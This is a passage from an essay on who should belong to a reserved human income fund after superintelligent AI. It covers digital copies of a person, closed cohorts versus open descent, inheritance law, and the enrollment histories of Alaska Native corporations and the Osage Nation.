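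A similarity test wouldn't stop a person from claiming extra shares by editing her copies. Schwitzgebel describes a continuum from exact duplicates, through ready-made adolescent minds that parents customise, to infants who blend the features of two parents. A legislature would have to draw an arbitrary line on that continuum, and a forum commenter warns that any required percentage of difference would be too easy to game. It would be better to ask who made the new mind, because editing doesn't change that.

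### Copies too poor to live

Splitting a person's share among her copies protects other members by letting the copies become poor. Nadia's 2,000 units can run 2,000 minds at human speed, so after eleven doublings, each of the 2,048 Nadias would have slightly too little to run at that speed all year. A digital mind can run more slowly or switch itself off for part of the year, so they wouldn't starve as humans would. But with 100,000 copies, each could run at human speed for only about a week a year.

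Some moral theories would encourage copying even when it leaves each person worse off. In another of Briggs and Nolan's cases, a doctor can split a dying patient into two people who live just as long but suffer chronic pain. Each is slightly more than half as well off as the patient would have been, so total well-being rises. Someone who cares only about the total should tell the doctor to keep splitting, even though everyone is worse off than the single patient would have been. A legislature that rejects this reasoning could prohibit copying that would push anyone below a minimum income, or require the person making the copies to set money aside first.

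A biological original would be in the most danger. Suppose Nadia never gave up her body, which needs 1,000 units a year, and made the 99 copies from a harmless scan. An equal split would leave her with 20 units, and she would starve while each copy had twenty times what it needed. The fund could prevent this by first covering everyone's living costs, which total 1,099 units, and then dividing the other 901 equally. Nadia would then get about 1,009 units and each copy about 10. Her share could support up to 1,000 copies this way, but with any more, she or some of the copies would have too little to live on.

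## Should the class close at a founding date or admit descendants?

Most members will never copy themselves, but many will have children. Suppose again that 100 members, all alive when the fund began, share 200,000 units a year. Each gets 2,000 and needs 1,000 to live. If they age and die as people do now, hardly any will be left after a century, and the membership rule determines who, if anyone, takes their place.

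A *closed cohort* is a class fixed at a founding date, so nobody born later can join in their own right. When a member dies, their share can either end or pass to heirs. Under *open descent*, every descendant of a member becomes a member with a new share. The splitting rule that kept Nadia's copies from using up the pool can also apply to children.

| Rule | What a child of members gets at birth | What happens to a share at death |
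|---|---|---|
| Closed cohort, shares lapse | Nothing | It returns to the pool or to society |
| Closed cohort, shares inherited | Nothing | It goes to whoever the will names |
| Splitting by family line | Part of the parents' shares | It goes to the children equally |
| Open descent | A new share, as large as anyone's | It ends |

If lapsed shares stay in the pool, the survivors of a closed cohort get steadily richer. The last ten founders would receive 20,000 units each, and each would gain from the deaths of the others. If lapsed shares go to the rest of society instead, the human share shrinks to nothing as the founders die. But Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that technology could free people from ageing soon after superintelligence arrives. If so, the founders may not die, and a closed cohort might become a permanent aristocracy among humans who have no shares.

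Inheritance preserves the shares but lets them pass to nonhuman owners, since a founder could leave one to a museum or a digital mind. Alaska Native corporations and the Osage Nation both started from fixed rolls, so their histories provide some evidence of how such rules work over time.

### Compensation for a shared risk

The best argument for a founding date is that the people alive on it were exposed to a risk. Building superintelligent AI may carry some chance of killing everyone, including people who had no say in it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They argue that if the AI turns out well, fairness requires that she and everyone else who was exposed get some of the benefits. They generalise this into a *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which policymakers should consider compensating people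 for the risks that others impose on them. The principle matters most when nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, for example because they would be dead.

A boy born twenty years after a safe transition was never in danger from it, so he has no claim to compensation for the risk. But the argument doesn't support equal shares among those who were in danger. If the chance of death was 10%, a baby with 80 years ahead of her lost eight years of expected life, and a man with four years left lost less than five months. Compensation in proportion to the loss would give her twenty times his share.

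Compensation is also owed in a definite amount, so once the fund has paid it, the founders have no further claim on this ground, however long they live. If a founder dies before receiving all of it, the rest would normally belong to her estate, so the argument supports inheritable shares better than shares that lapse at death.

The debt is also owed to any digital minds with interests of their own that were running at the time, because they faced the danger too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers may owe compensation to AI systems that they restricted for the sake of public safety. A legislature that relied on risk alone would have to explain why those systems were not founders.

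### Do only existing people have claims?

Another argument for closing the class comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy about choices that affect who exists. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley sorts person-affecting views by which people they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare doesn't matter in the same way as everyone else's. The extra people are future people on *presentism*, and people whose existence depends on our choice on *necessitarianism*.

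Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, illustrates the appeal of such views with an example. Pressing a button would cause a woman called Eve to pop into existence and enjoy 60 happy years. If you don't press it, you wrong nobody, because there is no Eve to complain. The founders could similarly argue that they don't have to accept smaller shares so that their unconceived grandchildren can exist, since people who never exist will not miss anything.

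That is a good reason for the founders not to subsidise births, but a closed cohort denies a share to people who have already been born. Eve has an obvious complaint if somebody presses the button and then lets her starve, even though she would have had none if nobody had pressed it.

Several person-affecting views can accommodate her complaint. Asymmetric ones count the bad lives of extra people in full and discount only the good ones, so they treat a rule that would leave later humans destitute as harmful from the start. Who counts as extra also changes over time. On the founding date, presentism excludes a girl who will be born in 2080, but in 2090 she is a present person and many of the founders are dead. Necessitarianism also includes her by then, because her existence no longer depends on anyone's choice. A permanently closed roll would continue to exclude people whom both views had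 come to include.

Thornley rejects all person-affecting views, which are based on the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. The argument uses cases of fission, in which one person divides into several. If the resulting people count as extra people, person-affecting views have difficulty with what the original person would want for them. Thornley argues that defenders of these views must either give up the spirit of the idea they started from or accept demands much like those the views were meant to avoid, such as large sacrifices for the sake of additional lives.

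### The objection from people born later

Suppose Ruth is born to two founders a year after the founding date, and her brother two years later. Their parents have 4,000 units between them, exactly enough to support a family of four, so they save nothing. If the cohort is closed and shares lapse at death, Ruth and her brother will have no income from the fund after their parents die, in an economy where wages may have fallen to the cost of running a machine.

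Ruth needs as much food as her parents did, reproduces as slowly, and is just as vulnerable to competition from digital minds. Every reason for reserving a share for her parents applies to her too, except compensation for risk.

Dennis (2014) argues that it would be arbitrary for one generation to be entitled to more than a later one because it came first. Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, holds that justice entitles everyone, including future generations, to an equitable share of the benefits of the world's natural resources. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, concludes that rights to natural resources entitle each person to an unconditional initial capital sum. This is close to open descent, except that the payment comes once instead of every year. All three discuss resources that nobody made, so their arguments apply more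 easily to stars than to the profits of a machine somebody built.

Ruth's disadvantage differs from the ordinary gap between young and old because she will never age into the founding cohort, so it will last her whole life. *Justice Between Generations*, an encyclopedia article, explains why this matters. If equality is the aim, the young can fairly have less than the old, provided that everyone's shares have evened out by the end of their lives.

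A defender of the closed roll might reply that Ruth had no rights when the founders drew it up. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (Steiner and Vallentyne, 2009) describes a theory on which rights protect the capacity to choose, so people who don't exist yet have none. But the paper also points out that if someone sets a bomb today that is certain to kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow, the bomber arguably violates her rights, because she has them when the bomb goes off. A membership rule that leaves Ruth penniless in forty years is much like the bomb, because she will have rights when it affects her.

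Steiner and Vallentyne leave open whether future people have rights, but they consider what would follow if they do. The weakest limit they discuss bars people with more than a decent share from taking further resources if doing so harms anyone with less than that. If 1,000 units a year is a decent share, founders with 2,000 would break this limit by leaving Ruth with nothing. They could keep most of the surplus as long as she had enough.

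Full equality between generations would require much more. Thornley imagines a future in which Earth supports ten billion people a century for a billion years, or a hundred quadrillion lives in all. If all of them had an equal claim to a non-renewable resource, the eight billion people alive today could use 0.000008% of it. In *On Environmental Justice, Part II*, Mazor rejects a strictly equal division of natural resources between generations in favour of one that allows exceptions. *Natural Resources*, a paper on what equality demands, also disputes that an equal share is a birthright.

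The problem is much smaller for a fund that pays out income and keeps its capital. Payments stop when a member dies, so each generation can draw the 200,000 units in turn, and Ruth competes only with people who are alive at the same time. The founders would have to leave the capital unspent, which they might be reluctant to do if none of their children could benefit from it.

### Should the dead have a share?

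If being born late is a poor reason to exclude people, being born early might be too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving past generations at least 1% of humanity's allocation. They think people can arguably benefit after they die, for example if others carry out their wishes, promote their values or build more or less accurate replicas of them.

The dead have a weaker case than Ruth. Nobody can rescue them from hunger, and they were not exposed to the transition, although human extinction would have destroyed much of what they hoped would outlast them. Steiner and Vallentyne believe that dead people have no rights. But a 1% allocation would take little from the living. In the example, all the dead together would receive 2,000 units a year, the same as one living member, and each of the 100 members would give up 20 units. Replicas would take more if the fund admitted each of them as a member,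 so the dead should have a fixed budget and no memberships.

### Three generations of splitting

Under splitting, a founding couple holds two founders' shares, so if they have *c* children, each child holds 2/*c* of a founder's share once both parents have died. If the descendants in each generation marry people with equal holdings and also have *c* children per couple, each descendant holds (2/*c*)^*k* of a founder's share after *k* generations. With four children per couple, that is one eighth after three generations.

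| Children per couple | Each child gets | Each grandchild gets | Each great-grandchild gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,333 | 889 | 593 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |

Great-grandchildren have a quarter of what they need to live if each couple in the family has four children, and sixteen times what they need if each couple has one.

Open descent produces the same result if every couple has four children. The 100 founders have 800 great-grandchildren, and 200,000 divided by 800 is again 250. The two rules differ only when families differ in size. Suppose half the founding couples start lines that have four children in every generation, the other half start lines that have two, and the lines don't intermarry:

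| Line | Great-grandchildren | Each gets under splitting | Each gets under open descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four children per couple | 400 | 250 | 444 |
| Two children per couple | 50 | 2,000 | 444 |

Splitting keeps the small families comfortable but leaves the large ones destitute. Open descent is less unequal, but nobody has enough to live on, and the large families' descendants receive 89% of the money. If the cohort were closed and shares lapsed, none of these 450 people would receive anything by then.

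When large families are rare, open descent looks much better. If only one of the 50 founding couples starts a four-child line, there are 114 great-grandchildren. Each receives 1,754 units, so the 98 from other families lose 246 apiece. Splitting would prevent that loss, but it would leave the 16 in the large family with 250 units each because of decisions their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents made. Which rule is fairer depends partly on whose shares should shrink when a child is born.

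A growing fund would also make it easier to admit descendants. If each couple has four children and a generation takes 30 years, the population grows eightfold in 90 years, or 2.3% a year. A fund that grew as fast could pay every newcomer a full share without reducing anyone else's. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a similar limit for digital minds. People could occasionally create a new one without endowing it first, so long as the population grew no faster than the economy. Biological humans might stay within such a limit for centuries without anyone enforcing it, but not forever, because growth of 2.3% a year would multiply the population roughly ten billion times in a thousand years. Bostrom and colleagues expect evolution to favour people who use prosperity to raise larger families.

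### How inheritance law closes a class

American courts have long had rules for gifts to groups that can grow, which Waggoner (2007) describes in *Class Gifts under the Restatement (Third) of Property*. A will that leaves $100,000 "to my children" makes a *class gift*, which identifies the beneficiaries by a group label. Suppose the testator had three children when she signed the will and two more afterwards, and one of the first three died childless before her. The four survivors receive $25,000 each. If the will had said "to my three children, A, B, and C", the two younger children would ordinarily get nothing from the gift. A closed cohort works like the second will, but with several billion named beneficiaries.

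Under the *rule of convenience*, a class closes once any beneficiary is entitled to payment. Each beneficiary takes a fraction of the whole, and nobody can calculate that fraction until the number of beneficiaries is fixed. For an immediate gift in a will, the class closes the day the testator dies, even though the executors pay later, because a later date would give people time to manipulate the numbers. The law firm Hull & Hull (2018) explains that the class also closes at the death if the will promises each member a fixed sum, such as $1,000, because otherwise nobody could know how much the estate owed. Guaranteeing every human a quadrillionth of the universe would create the same problem if the class stayed open.

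A fund that pays every year needs a fixed number of recipients only on each payment day. It could close the roll on the first of January, pay everyone on it, and reopen it for the next year's births. The reasoning behind the rule of convenience therefore doesn't support closing the class permanently.

Inheritance law also distinguishes gifts to children from gifts to descendants. A gift to "my children" is split equally among them, but a gift to "my descendants" usually passes *by representation*, so the children of a dead child share what their parent would have received. If a founder leaves 2,000 units to descendants, and those are a living daughter and three children of a dead son, the daughter gets 1,000 and each grandchild gets about 333. An equal split would give all four of them 500.

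This is essentially a rule for splitting a share between the branches of a family, which suits a grandmother who cares equally about her daughter's family and her son's. A state that reserves a share because each human needs an income has less reason to care which branch someone was born into.

### Who counts as a descendant?

Adoption is the easiest way to turn an outsider into a relative. In one case that Waggoner cites, a woman of 58 adopted a friend of 44 to make the friend the sole beneficiary of her mother's trust, and the Iowa court refused to include the friend. Under the Restatement's rule for gifts in someone else's will, an adopted person generally counts only if the adopter adopted them as a minor or acted as their parent during their childhood. A reserved share would rarely need this rule for human children, since nearly all of them would descend from founders anyway, but the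 rule would matter if members began adopting digital minds.

A closed cohort would need a rule for embryos frozen before the founding date. If conception were enough for membership, a couple could store twenty embryos and hold twenty places for as long as the embryos stayed frozen. The Maine Legislature's *Class gifts construed to accord with intestate succession; exceptions*, a current statute, counts a child as living at a given time if it was in the womb then and survives for 120 hours after birth. A closed cohort could use the same test, which would include a baby born a month after the founding date but exclude an embryo in storage.

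Children conceived after a parent's death are a harder case, and lawmakers have compromised by setting time limits. Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for American states, such a child can count as alive at the parent's death if the parent consented and the child is in the womb within 36 months or born within 45 (Kurtz and Waggoner 2009, *The UPC Addresses the Class-Gift and Intestacy Rights of Children*). These limits give a widow time to grieve and to try more than once to conceive, but let the estate settle eventually. California is stricter, requiring signed consent, notice within four months and a pregnancy within two years (Public.Law, *CA Prob Code Section 249.5*).

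The best-known dispute is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Astrue v. Capato* (2012). Karen Capato had twins eighteen months after her husband died of cancer, using sperm he had frozen, and applied for the Social Security benefits that go to a dead worker's children. The Court unanimously held that biological parentage alone did not entitle the twins to benefits. Since they relied on no other route, they qualified only if they could inherit from their father without a will under the law of Florida, where he had lived, and they could not. The Court also deferred to the agency's reading of the statute, under a doctrine it abandoned in 2024, but it relied mainly on the statute itself. Congress had designed the benefit primarily for people the worker supported while alive.

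That test is imperfect. Education Week (2012) quotes the Court as acknowledging that a child conceived shortly before the father's death may qualify without ever having received his support. But the Court was right to look to the purpose of the payment. Twins conceived after the founding date have no claim to a reserved share if it compensates people for a past risk, but if it exists because humans can no longer earn a living, their claim does not depend on when their father died.

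Suppose a woman freezes her eggs, uploads destructively and hires a surrogate five years later. Kurtz and Waggoner explain that parentage under the code depends mainly on consent and conduct. A sperm or egg donor who never meant to be a parent isn't one, and people who arrange a surrogate birth become the parents if a court says so or if they act as parents within two years. This applies even if the surrogacy contract was illegal, because the child still needs a legal parent. An upload with a robot body could do most of what a parent does. But if the law says that the mother died when she uploaded, the child was conceived two years after the code's deadline. Open descent could avoid the question by admitting every child with a member's genes. Under splitting, the child could draw on the mother's share only if uploading had not ended it.

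A digital mind designed from two members' traits has no genes. The code would exclude it, because it defines assisted reproduction as a way of causing pregnancy. A legislature that kept the emphasis on consent and conduct but dropped the pregnancy requirement could admit any digital mind that two members had agreed to create and raise. The years needed to raise a child would limit the numbers at first, but an upload running at a thousand times human speed could raise a great many children, and open descent would then let them dilute each member's share almost without limit.

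Splitting founders' shares among their descendants would protect other families however the law defined a descendant, but each additional sibling would still reduce the others' shares. If two founders leave one human child and four digital ones, an equal split gives each child 800 units, which is too little for the human and 800 times what each digital child needs. Covering living costs first and splitting the rest equally, as the fund could do for Nadia and her copies, would give the human child about 1,599 units and each digital sibling about 600.

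## What happened when Alaska Native corporations and the Osage Nation fixed their rolls?

Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples in 1971 by creating companies for them to own. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act transferred about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, mostly to twelve regional corporations and many more village ones. As the journalist Meghan Sullivan explains, people who were at least one-quarter Alaska Native and born by December 18, 1971, the day the Act became law, could receive 100 shares in their regional corporation. Anyone born later had to wait for a relative to pass shares on.

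Holders can't sell this stock or borrow against it. The current text of the Act, in the House Natural Resources Committee's *Comparative Print* (2026), lets them leave it to heirs or give it to close relatives, and many have. Bristol Bay Native Corporation, in southwest Alaska, began with about 5,500 shareholders. Its chief executive, Jason Metrokin, says in KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* that it now has about 12,000. If nearly all the original stock still exists, the average holding has fallen from 100 shares to about 46.

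Some people inherited much less than that. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Justin Gatten, a 37-year-old father of four in Utqiagvik, on Alaska's north coast. His village corporation owned 340 square miles around the town and offered homesites to its original shareholders. Gatten, who had inherited ten shares, didn't qualify, so he rented an old quonset hut that needed water deliveries up to twice a day. The closed roll deprived him of access to his ancestors' land as well as most of a dividend.

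### When could the corporations reopen?

The U.S. Congress' *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988), which became law on February 3, 1988, let Native corporations issue new stock to later generations. Bristol Bay Native Corporation and Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Historical Spotlight* (2025) wrongly date the change to 1991, probably because people call the law the "1991 amendments", after the year when the original ban on selling shares was due to expire.

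The 1988 law let each corporation's shareholders vote to issue stock to Natives born after the cutoff, to Natives who had qualified in 1971 but missed enrollment, and to Natives aged 65 or over. "Native" still generally meant someone with at least a quarter Native ancestry. The law now also allows stock for "descendants of Natives", regardless of how much Native ancestry they have. Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025) dates that change to 1992, which is plausible because the U.S. Government Publishing Office lists an amending act dated October 14 of that year.

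The Act gives existing shareholders a lot of protection. Nobody can receive more than 100 of the new shares. A corporation can cancel them when the holder dies, without paying the estate, and can limit their voting rights or forbid holders to give them away. New shares carry a right to certain distributions only if a majority of the existing holders entitled to those payments separately agrees. At Sealaska, the regional corporation for Southeast Alaska, original shares pay more than descendants' shares because of a formula for sharing natural resource earnings, according to the public radio station KTOO.

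### Three votes

In 2007, Sealaska's shareholders opened its roll to descendants who could document one-quarter Native ancestry with a federal certificate. In June 2022, they voted to drop that requirement. Sealaska (2022) counted 750,283 votes in favor and 497,946 against, which it reported as 57% and 40%. Those percentages can't be shares of the same total. Counting only votes for or against, 60% were in favor.

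These votes are counted by share, so a person with 100 shares has 100 times as many votes as a person with one. That may help explain why an earlier survey was more favorable to dropping the ancestry fraction. Alaska Public Media's *Sealaska shareholders to decide whether to remove blood quantum requirement* (2022) reports that about 4,000 of Sealaska's 23,000 shareholders responded in November 2021, and that 69% of them wanted to drop the fraction while 23% wanted to keep it. Those who responded may also have cared more about change than other shareholders.

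Before the vote, Sealaska said that removing the fraction would make up to 17,000 descendants eligible, some of whom had enough Native ancestry but incorrect government records. KTOO gives a later estimate of about 15,000 over twenty years. Angela Michaud, the first person to enroll, already sat on the board but owned only one share, a gift from her grandmother. When she enrolled, she received 100 more for life.

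Bristol Bay and Bering Straits both voted on October 4, 2025, to open their rolls to descendants, and neither required them to prove what fraction of their ancestry is Native. Metrokin reported about 86% approval at Bristol Bay on roughly 60% turnout, so a little over half of all the voting stock supported opening. Bering Straits called its result overwhelming. Six of the twelve regional corporations had already opened their rolls, so these votes brought the total to at least eight.

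New descendants receive 20 shares at Bristol Bay and 50 at Bering Straits. Both corporations issue these as "life estate" stock, which ends when the holder dies. People who missed the original enrollment receive a full 100 shares on the same terms as the founders, but hardly any of them are left. Bering Straits expects fewer than 30.

### What the founders stood to lose

Metrokin expects roughly 12,000 descendants to be eligible at Bristol Bay. The founders' shares number about 550,000, and 12,000 people with 20 shares each would add 240,000. In Bristol Bay Native Corporation's *2025 BBNC Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2025), the corporation says it paid shareholders about $31 million in the previous year. If that total stayed the same and every share received an equal payment, the results would be:

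| Shares for each descendant | Total shares | Yearly payment on 100 old shares | Yearly payment to each descendant | Loss on old shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550,000 | $5,636 | $0 | 0% |
| 20 | 790,000 | $3,924 | $785 | 30% |
| 100 | 1,750,000 | $1,771 | $1,771 | 69% |

The figures are rough, and the loss could be smaller. Not everyone eligible will apply, and the board decides whether and when to pay anything on descendants' shares.

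Votes are also proportional to shares. With 20 shares each, the newcomers would hold about 30% of the stock, and holders of the old shares would still control the company. With 100 each, the newcomers would hold 69% and could elect the board.

The corporation hopes that dividends on old shares won't fall. To pay everyone at the old rate, it would have to distribute about $44.5 million a year, an increase of 44%. If enrollment were spread over a decade, distributions would need to grow by only 3.7% a year. But the founders would still bear the cost, because without the newcomers the same growth would have raised their payments by 44%.

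The life interest limits dilution across generations. Suppose three generations of 12,000 descendants enroll in turn, each after the previous one has died. With life-interest shares, there are never more than 240,000 new shares at once, and the old shares keep 70% of the payout. If the new shares were inheritable, there would be 720,000 of them by the third generation, and the old shares would get 43%.

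Small life-interest shares slow dilution but don't cap it. Enrollment at Bristol Bay will stay open indefinitely, so if the number of living descendants doubled to 24,000, the old shares' portion would fall to 53%. The founders' own stock can still be inherited, so one cousin may end up with 120 shares and another with 20, depending on their grandparents' wills.

Bering Straits accepted a much bigger dilution. It had almost 8,300 shareholders before the vote and expects that number to triple within five years of opening enrollment. That would add about 16,600 people with 50 shares each, or 830,000 new shares, compared with about 633,000 issued to its 6,333 founders. If the total payout stayed the same, each old share would lose about 57% of its income. The new shares also carry full voting rights, so their holders could soon outvote the holders of the old shares.

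### Why shareholders resisted, and why they changed their minds

Bristol Bay surveyed its shareholders about opening the roll over forty years before it held the vote. Support was 27% in 1984, when the law didn't yet allow new stock, then 47% in 1994, 69% in 2014 and 72% in 2024. The surveys used different methods, so small changes between them mean little, but a 45-point increase is hard to attribute to method alone.

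Early objections were mostly about money and control. Metrokin recalls worries that new stock would reduce the value and voting power of existing shares. Some shareholders depended on their dividends, particularly in rural areas with few well-paid jobs. Vikki Mata, a former Sealaska vice president who opposed the 2022 change, pointed out that food and gas prices were rising and that elders on fixed incomes needed every dollar.

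Other founders thought they had earned their larger payments. Afognak Native Corporation, whose shareholders have roots around Kodiak Island, was paying about $20,000 a year on 100 shares in 2021. Gerad Godfrey, a former board member, said this was possible only because the original shareholders had given up early timber dividends so that the company could invest the money. Meanwhile, their cousins in another village corporation were buying new outboard motors and four-wheelers. Having given up income is a better claim to larger payments than having been born first. Founders of a reserved human share could make the same claim if they had left income in the fund to build its capital. That would support repaying what they gave up, with a return, but not excluding their grandchildren forever.

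Godfrey grew up excluded from share ownership but later opposed issuing stock to descendants. He was born in 1972, a few months too late to receive shares, and watched three older siblings collect thousands of dollars. As a boy, he refused to help his father stuff envelopes for a board election because it wasn't his corporation. By the time he opposed issuing stock to descendants, he had inherited shares from his grandmother and joined corporate boards. He thought that growing up without shares had made him value them more.

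The law changed, but attitudes kept shifting for decades afterwards. One reason is that the founders were getting old. Bristol Bay Native Corporation's *2025 Fall Newsletter* (2025) presents enrollment as a practical response to an "aging base of original shareholders" and a way to keep the company under engaged owners. Another reason is that the cutoff divided families. Sealaska's board chair, Joe Nelson, was an original shareholder, but his younger sister was not.

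Family ties also change the financial calculation. If the payout is fixed, opening the roll cuts the income of a Bristol Bay couple who each hold 100 shares by 30%. If they have no descendants, the family simply loses that money. If they have five eligible children and grandchildren, the family's holding rises from 200 shares to 300 and its total income rises by about 4%. With ten eligible descendants, the family's income rises by 39%. A grandmother who cares about her grandchildren's income as much as her own could therefore vote for dilution and expect her family to gain.

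The number of new shares each descendant receives doesn't affect which couples gain. At 100 shares each, families would still need about the same number of descendants to break even, but the childless couple would lose 69% instead of 30%, and the couple with ten descendants would gain 89% instead of 39%. Giving each descendant fewer shares reduces these gains and losses, which makes it easier for people with few descendants to accept a rule that mainly benefits other families.

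By the time of the vote, about 60% of Bristol Bay's shareholders had received their stock as gifts or inheritances rather than as founders. The corporation thinks this explains part of the increase in support, because these holders are younger and may have siblings or cousins who received nothing. Some would also gain directly, since the Bering Straits rules let people who hold inherited stock enroll as descendants too. A woman with 30 inherited shares would then have 80, and her portion of the payout would be larger than before, even with the new shareholders.

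Promises about dividends also mattered. In Bristol Bay's 2014 survey, 50% said their support depended on benefits, particularly dividends, staying the same. Giving each descendant 20 shares and setting a goal of continued dividend growth both addressed that condition. Nobody knows how the vote would have gone with 100 shares each, but the board would have found it harder to make the same promise.

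Other corporations softened the dilution in different ways. When Sealaska opened enrollment in 2007 to descendants, who can't enroll until they turn 18, it gave its elders 100 extra nonvoting shares. Doyon, in Alaska's interior, issues 30 shares at birth and 70 more at 18. Kuukpik, a village corporation on the North Slope, chose to issue 50 shares at first and five more each year for a decade. These schedules mainly delay the dilution. Doyon's descendants still end up with 100 shares, so its older shareholders eventually face the full effect.

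All these bargains depended on existing members caring about the people they let in, who were their own children, nieces and neighbors. The newcomers' identity as Native people was at stake as well as their income. Humans voting on whether to admit uploads would have relatives among the applicants at first, but perhaps few ties to the uploads' later copies. The life interest would also do much less to limit dilution by members who never die.

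### What has happened since the votes

Checking who qualifies has taken longer than planned. Bristol Bay expected to review each application in about eight weeks and to pay descendants their first dividend in June 2026. It received thousands of applications, and Bristol Bay Native Corporation's *2026 Summer Newsletter* (2026) reported that it was still reviewing them and had not issued the new shares. Part of the delay came from checking that applicants didn't already hold shares in another regional corporation, which Metrokin said was "not nearly as straightforward as it may sound".

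Bering Straits had opened applications by the summer. Applicants need birth certificates, Social Security cards and documents linking them to an original shareholder, according to Bering Straits Native Corporation's *The Agluktuk* (2026). Natural descendants who were adopted by outsiders as children qualify, and so do people who were adopted into shareholders' families before they turned 18.

People the corporation approves will receive their shares in early 2027, too late for the 2026 payments. Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Beringia Settlement Trust Announces 2026 Shareholder and Elder Distributions* (2026) lists a regular payment of $13.50 a share, a record, after a special payment of $8.75 a share earlier in the year. Someone with 100 shares received $2,225. Eligible elders received another $2,100, regardless of how many shares they held. Of this, $1,600 was only for original shareholders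 aged 65 or over, which gives them some income that new shares don't directly dilute.

The corporation also has a permanent fund of about $95 million, which it intends to use from 2027 to support payments as new shareholders join. A 5% annual payout from the fund would provide $4.75 million. Paying $13.50 on each of 830,000 new shares would cost $11.2 million, so the corporation would need higher profits or have to pay less per share. The record payment in 2026 doesn't show whether new shares will dilute payments, because the new members hadn't joined yet.

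Calista, the regional corporation for part of western Alaska, has had more time to enroll people. Its shareholders opened enrollment in 2015 without requiring a minimum fraction of Native ancestry, and Sullivan reports that the number of shareholders grew from 13,000 to over 34,000, an increase of about 160%. The large enrollment that Bering Straits expects is therefore realistic. The increase also shows how many people a closed roll can leave out in little more than one generation, even though humans reproduce slowly.

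### The Osage headrights

The Osage Nation, in Oklahoma, also began with equal shares and a fixed roll, but its shares remained inheritable and no later vote created new ones. The Osage Allotment Act of 1906 kept the oil, gas and other minerals beneath the reservation as the Nation's common property. The final roll listed 2,229 people, including babies born before July 1, 1907. Each received a *headright*, the right to an equal part of the mineral income. Osages born later could get a headright only from someone who already had one.

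Oil made the headrights valuable. In the mid-1920s, one paid more than $12,000 a year, when many American workers earned less than $2,000. Headrights passed to the owner's heirs, who could include a white husband or wife, so outsiders could become rich by marrying an Osage and outliving her. Some outsiders killed to inherit sooner. The rancher William Hale arranged the murders of several relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman married to his nephew, so that their headrights would pass to her and eventually come under his family's control.

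In 1925, Congress barred most people without Indian ancestry from inheriting the headrights of Osages who were at least half Indian. The law reduced the motive for murder but did not recover the headrights that had already left Osage ownership. Non-Osages, including churches and universities, still own about a quarter of all headrights. If a quarter of a reserved human share of 200,000 units a year passed to outsiders in the same way, the share would stay the same size, but 50,000 units would go to owners it was not meant to protect.

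Alaska's rules limit this kind of leak better. Someone who is neither a Native nor a descendant of one can inherit original stock and collect dividends but can't vote it. The vote returns if the stock later passes to a Native or a descendant. A corporation can also adopt a rule that lets it buy the stock at fair value if the owner died without a will and such a person inherited it. Life-interest shares can't leak at all because they end when the holder dies. Since no one can inherit them, most of the motive for killing the holder is gone, though every other member still gains slightly from each death.

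Inheritance also split the Osage headrights into fractions. If each holder leaves equal shares to three children, each great-grandchild of the original holder inherits one twenty-seventh of a headright. The Nation now has about 25,000 citizens. Dividing the three-quarters of headrights still in Osage hands equally among them would give each citizen about a fifteenth of a headright. In practice, some hold the equivalent of several headrights, and many hold nothing.

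For much of the twentieth century, Osages without a headright couldn't vote in the Nation's elections either, so a child could grow up Osage and have no say in its government until they inherited a headright from a relative. A federal law of 2004 confirmed the Nation's right to decide its own membership, and its 2006 constitution gave the vote to every adult citizen, with citizenship based on descent from the old roll. The headrights stayed with their owners, who elect a separate council to manage the minerals. The Nation had reopened its citizenship without reducing anybody's income, which was probably the easiest reform to agree on, but Osages who had inherited no headright still received no share of the mineral income.

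Getting headrights back from outsiders has been slow. Under a 1984 law, non-Osage owners who want to sell a headright must first offer it to Osages or to the Nation, but they don't have to sell. Osage leaders have asked Congress to make it easier for willing owners to give headrights back. Even if every outside owner did so, the Nation would recover only about 560 headrights, less than one-fortieth of a headright for each citizen.

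## What have tribal enrollment rules and per capita payments shown?

The Osage Nation keeps its citizenship roll separate from its headrights, which are rights to shares of mineral income, so enrolling a new citizen doesn't reduce anyone else's mineral income. Nations that pay their members from casino profits usually have only one list for both membership and payment. Everyone on it gets a *per capita payment*, an equal cash payment from a common fund. If profits stay the same, adding members lowers each payment, as it would with a reserved human share, and removing members raises it.

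### Who decides who belongs

Native nations are governments that predate the United States, and they set their own rules for citizenship. The leading case began when the Santa Clara Pueblo, in New Mexico, refused to enroll Julia Martinez's children because their father was an outsider, although it enrolled the children of men who had married outsiders. Martinez sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribal governments to give people equal protection of their laws. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her without deciding whether the pueblo's rule was fair. Crawford (2025), in *Disenrollment as Citizenship Revocation*, explains that the pueblo was immune from such suits and that Congress had not authorized them against its officials. The Court called a tribe's right to define its own membership "central to its existence as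 an independent political community".

The ruling protects nations from a federal government that has tried more than once to dissolve them. But it leaves people with little recourse against *disenrollment*, in which a nation ends someone's membership. They can usually appeal only to the nation's own courts, if it has any. Galanda and Dreveskracht, in *Curing the Tribal Disenrollment Epidemic*, cite a 2008 brief complaining that the Pechanga Band, in California, had no court.

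A reserved human share would face a similar difficulty. Members who judged membership disputes would gain from every exclusion, but giving the decision to outsiders might let digital minds decide who counts as human.

### How a one-quarter rule runs out of members

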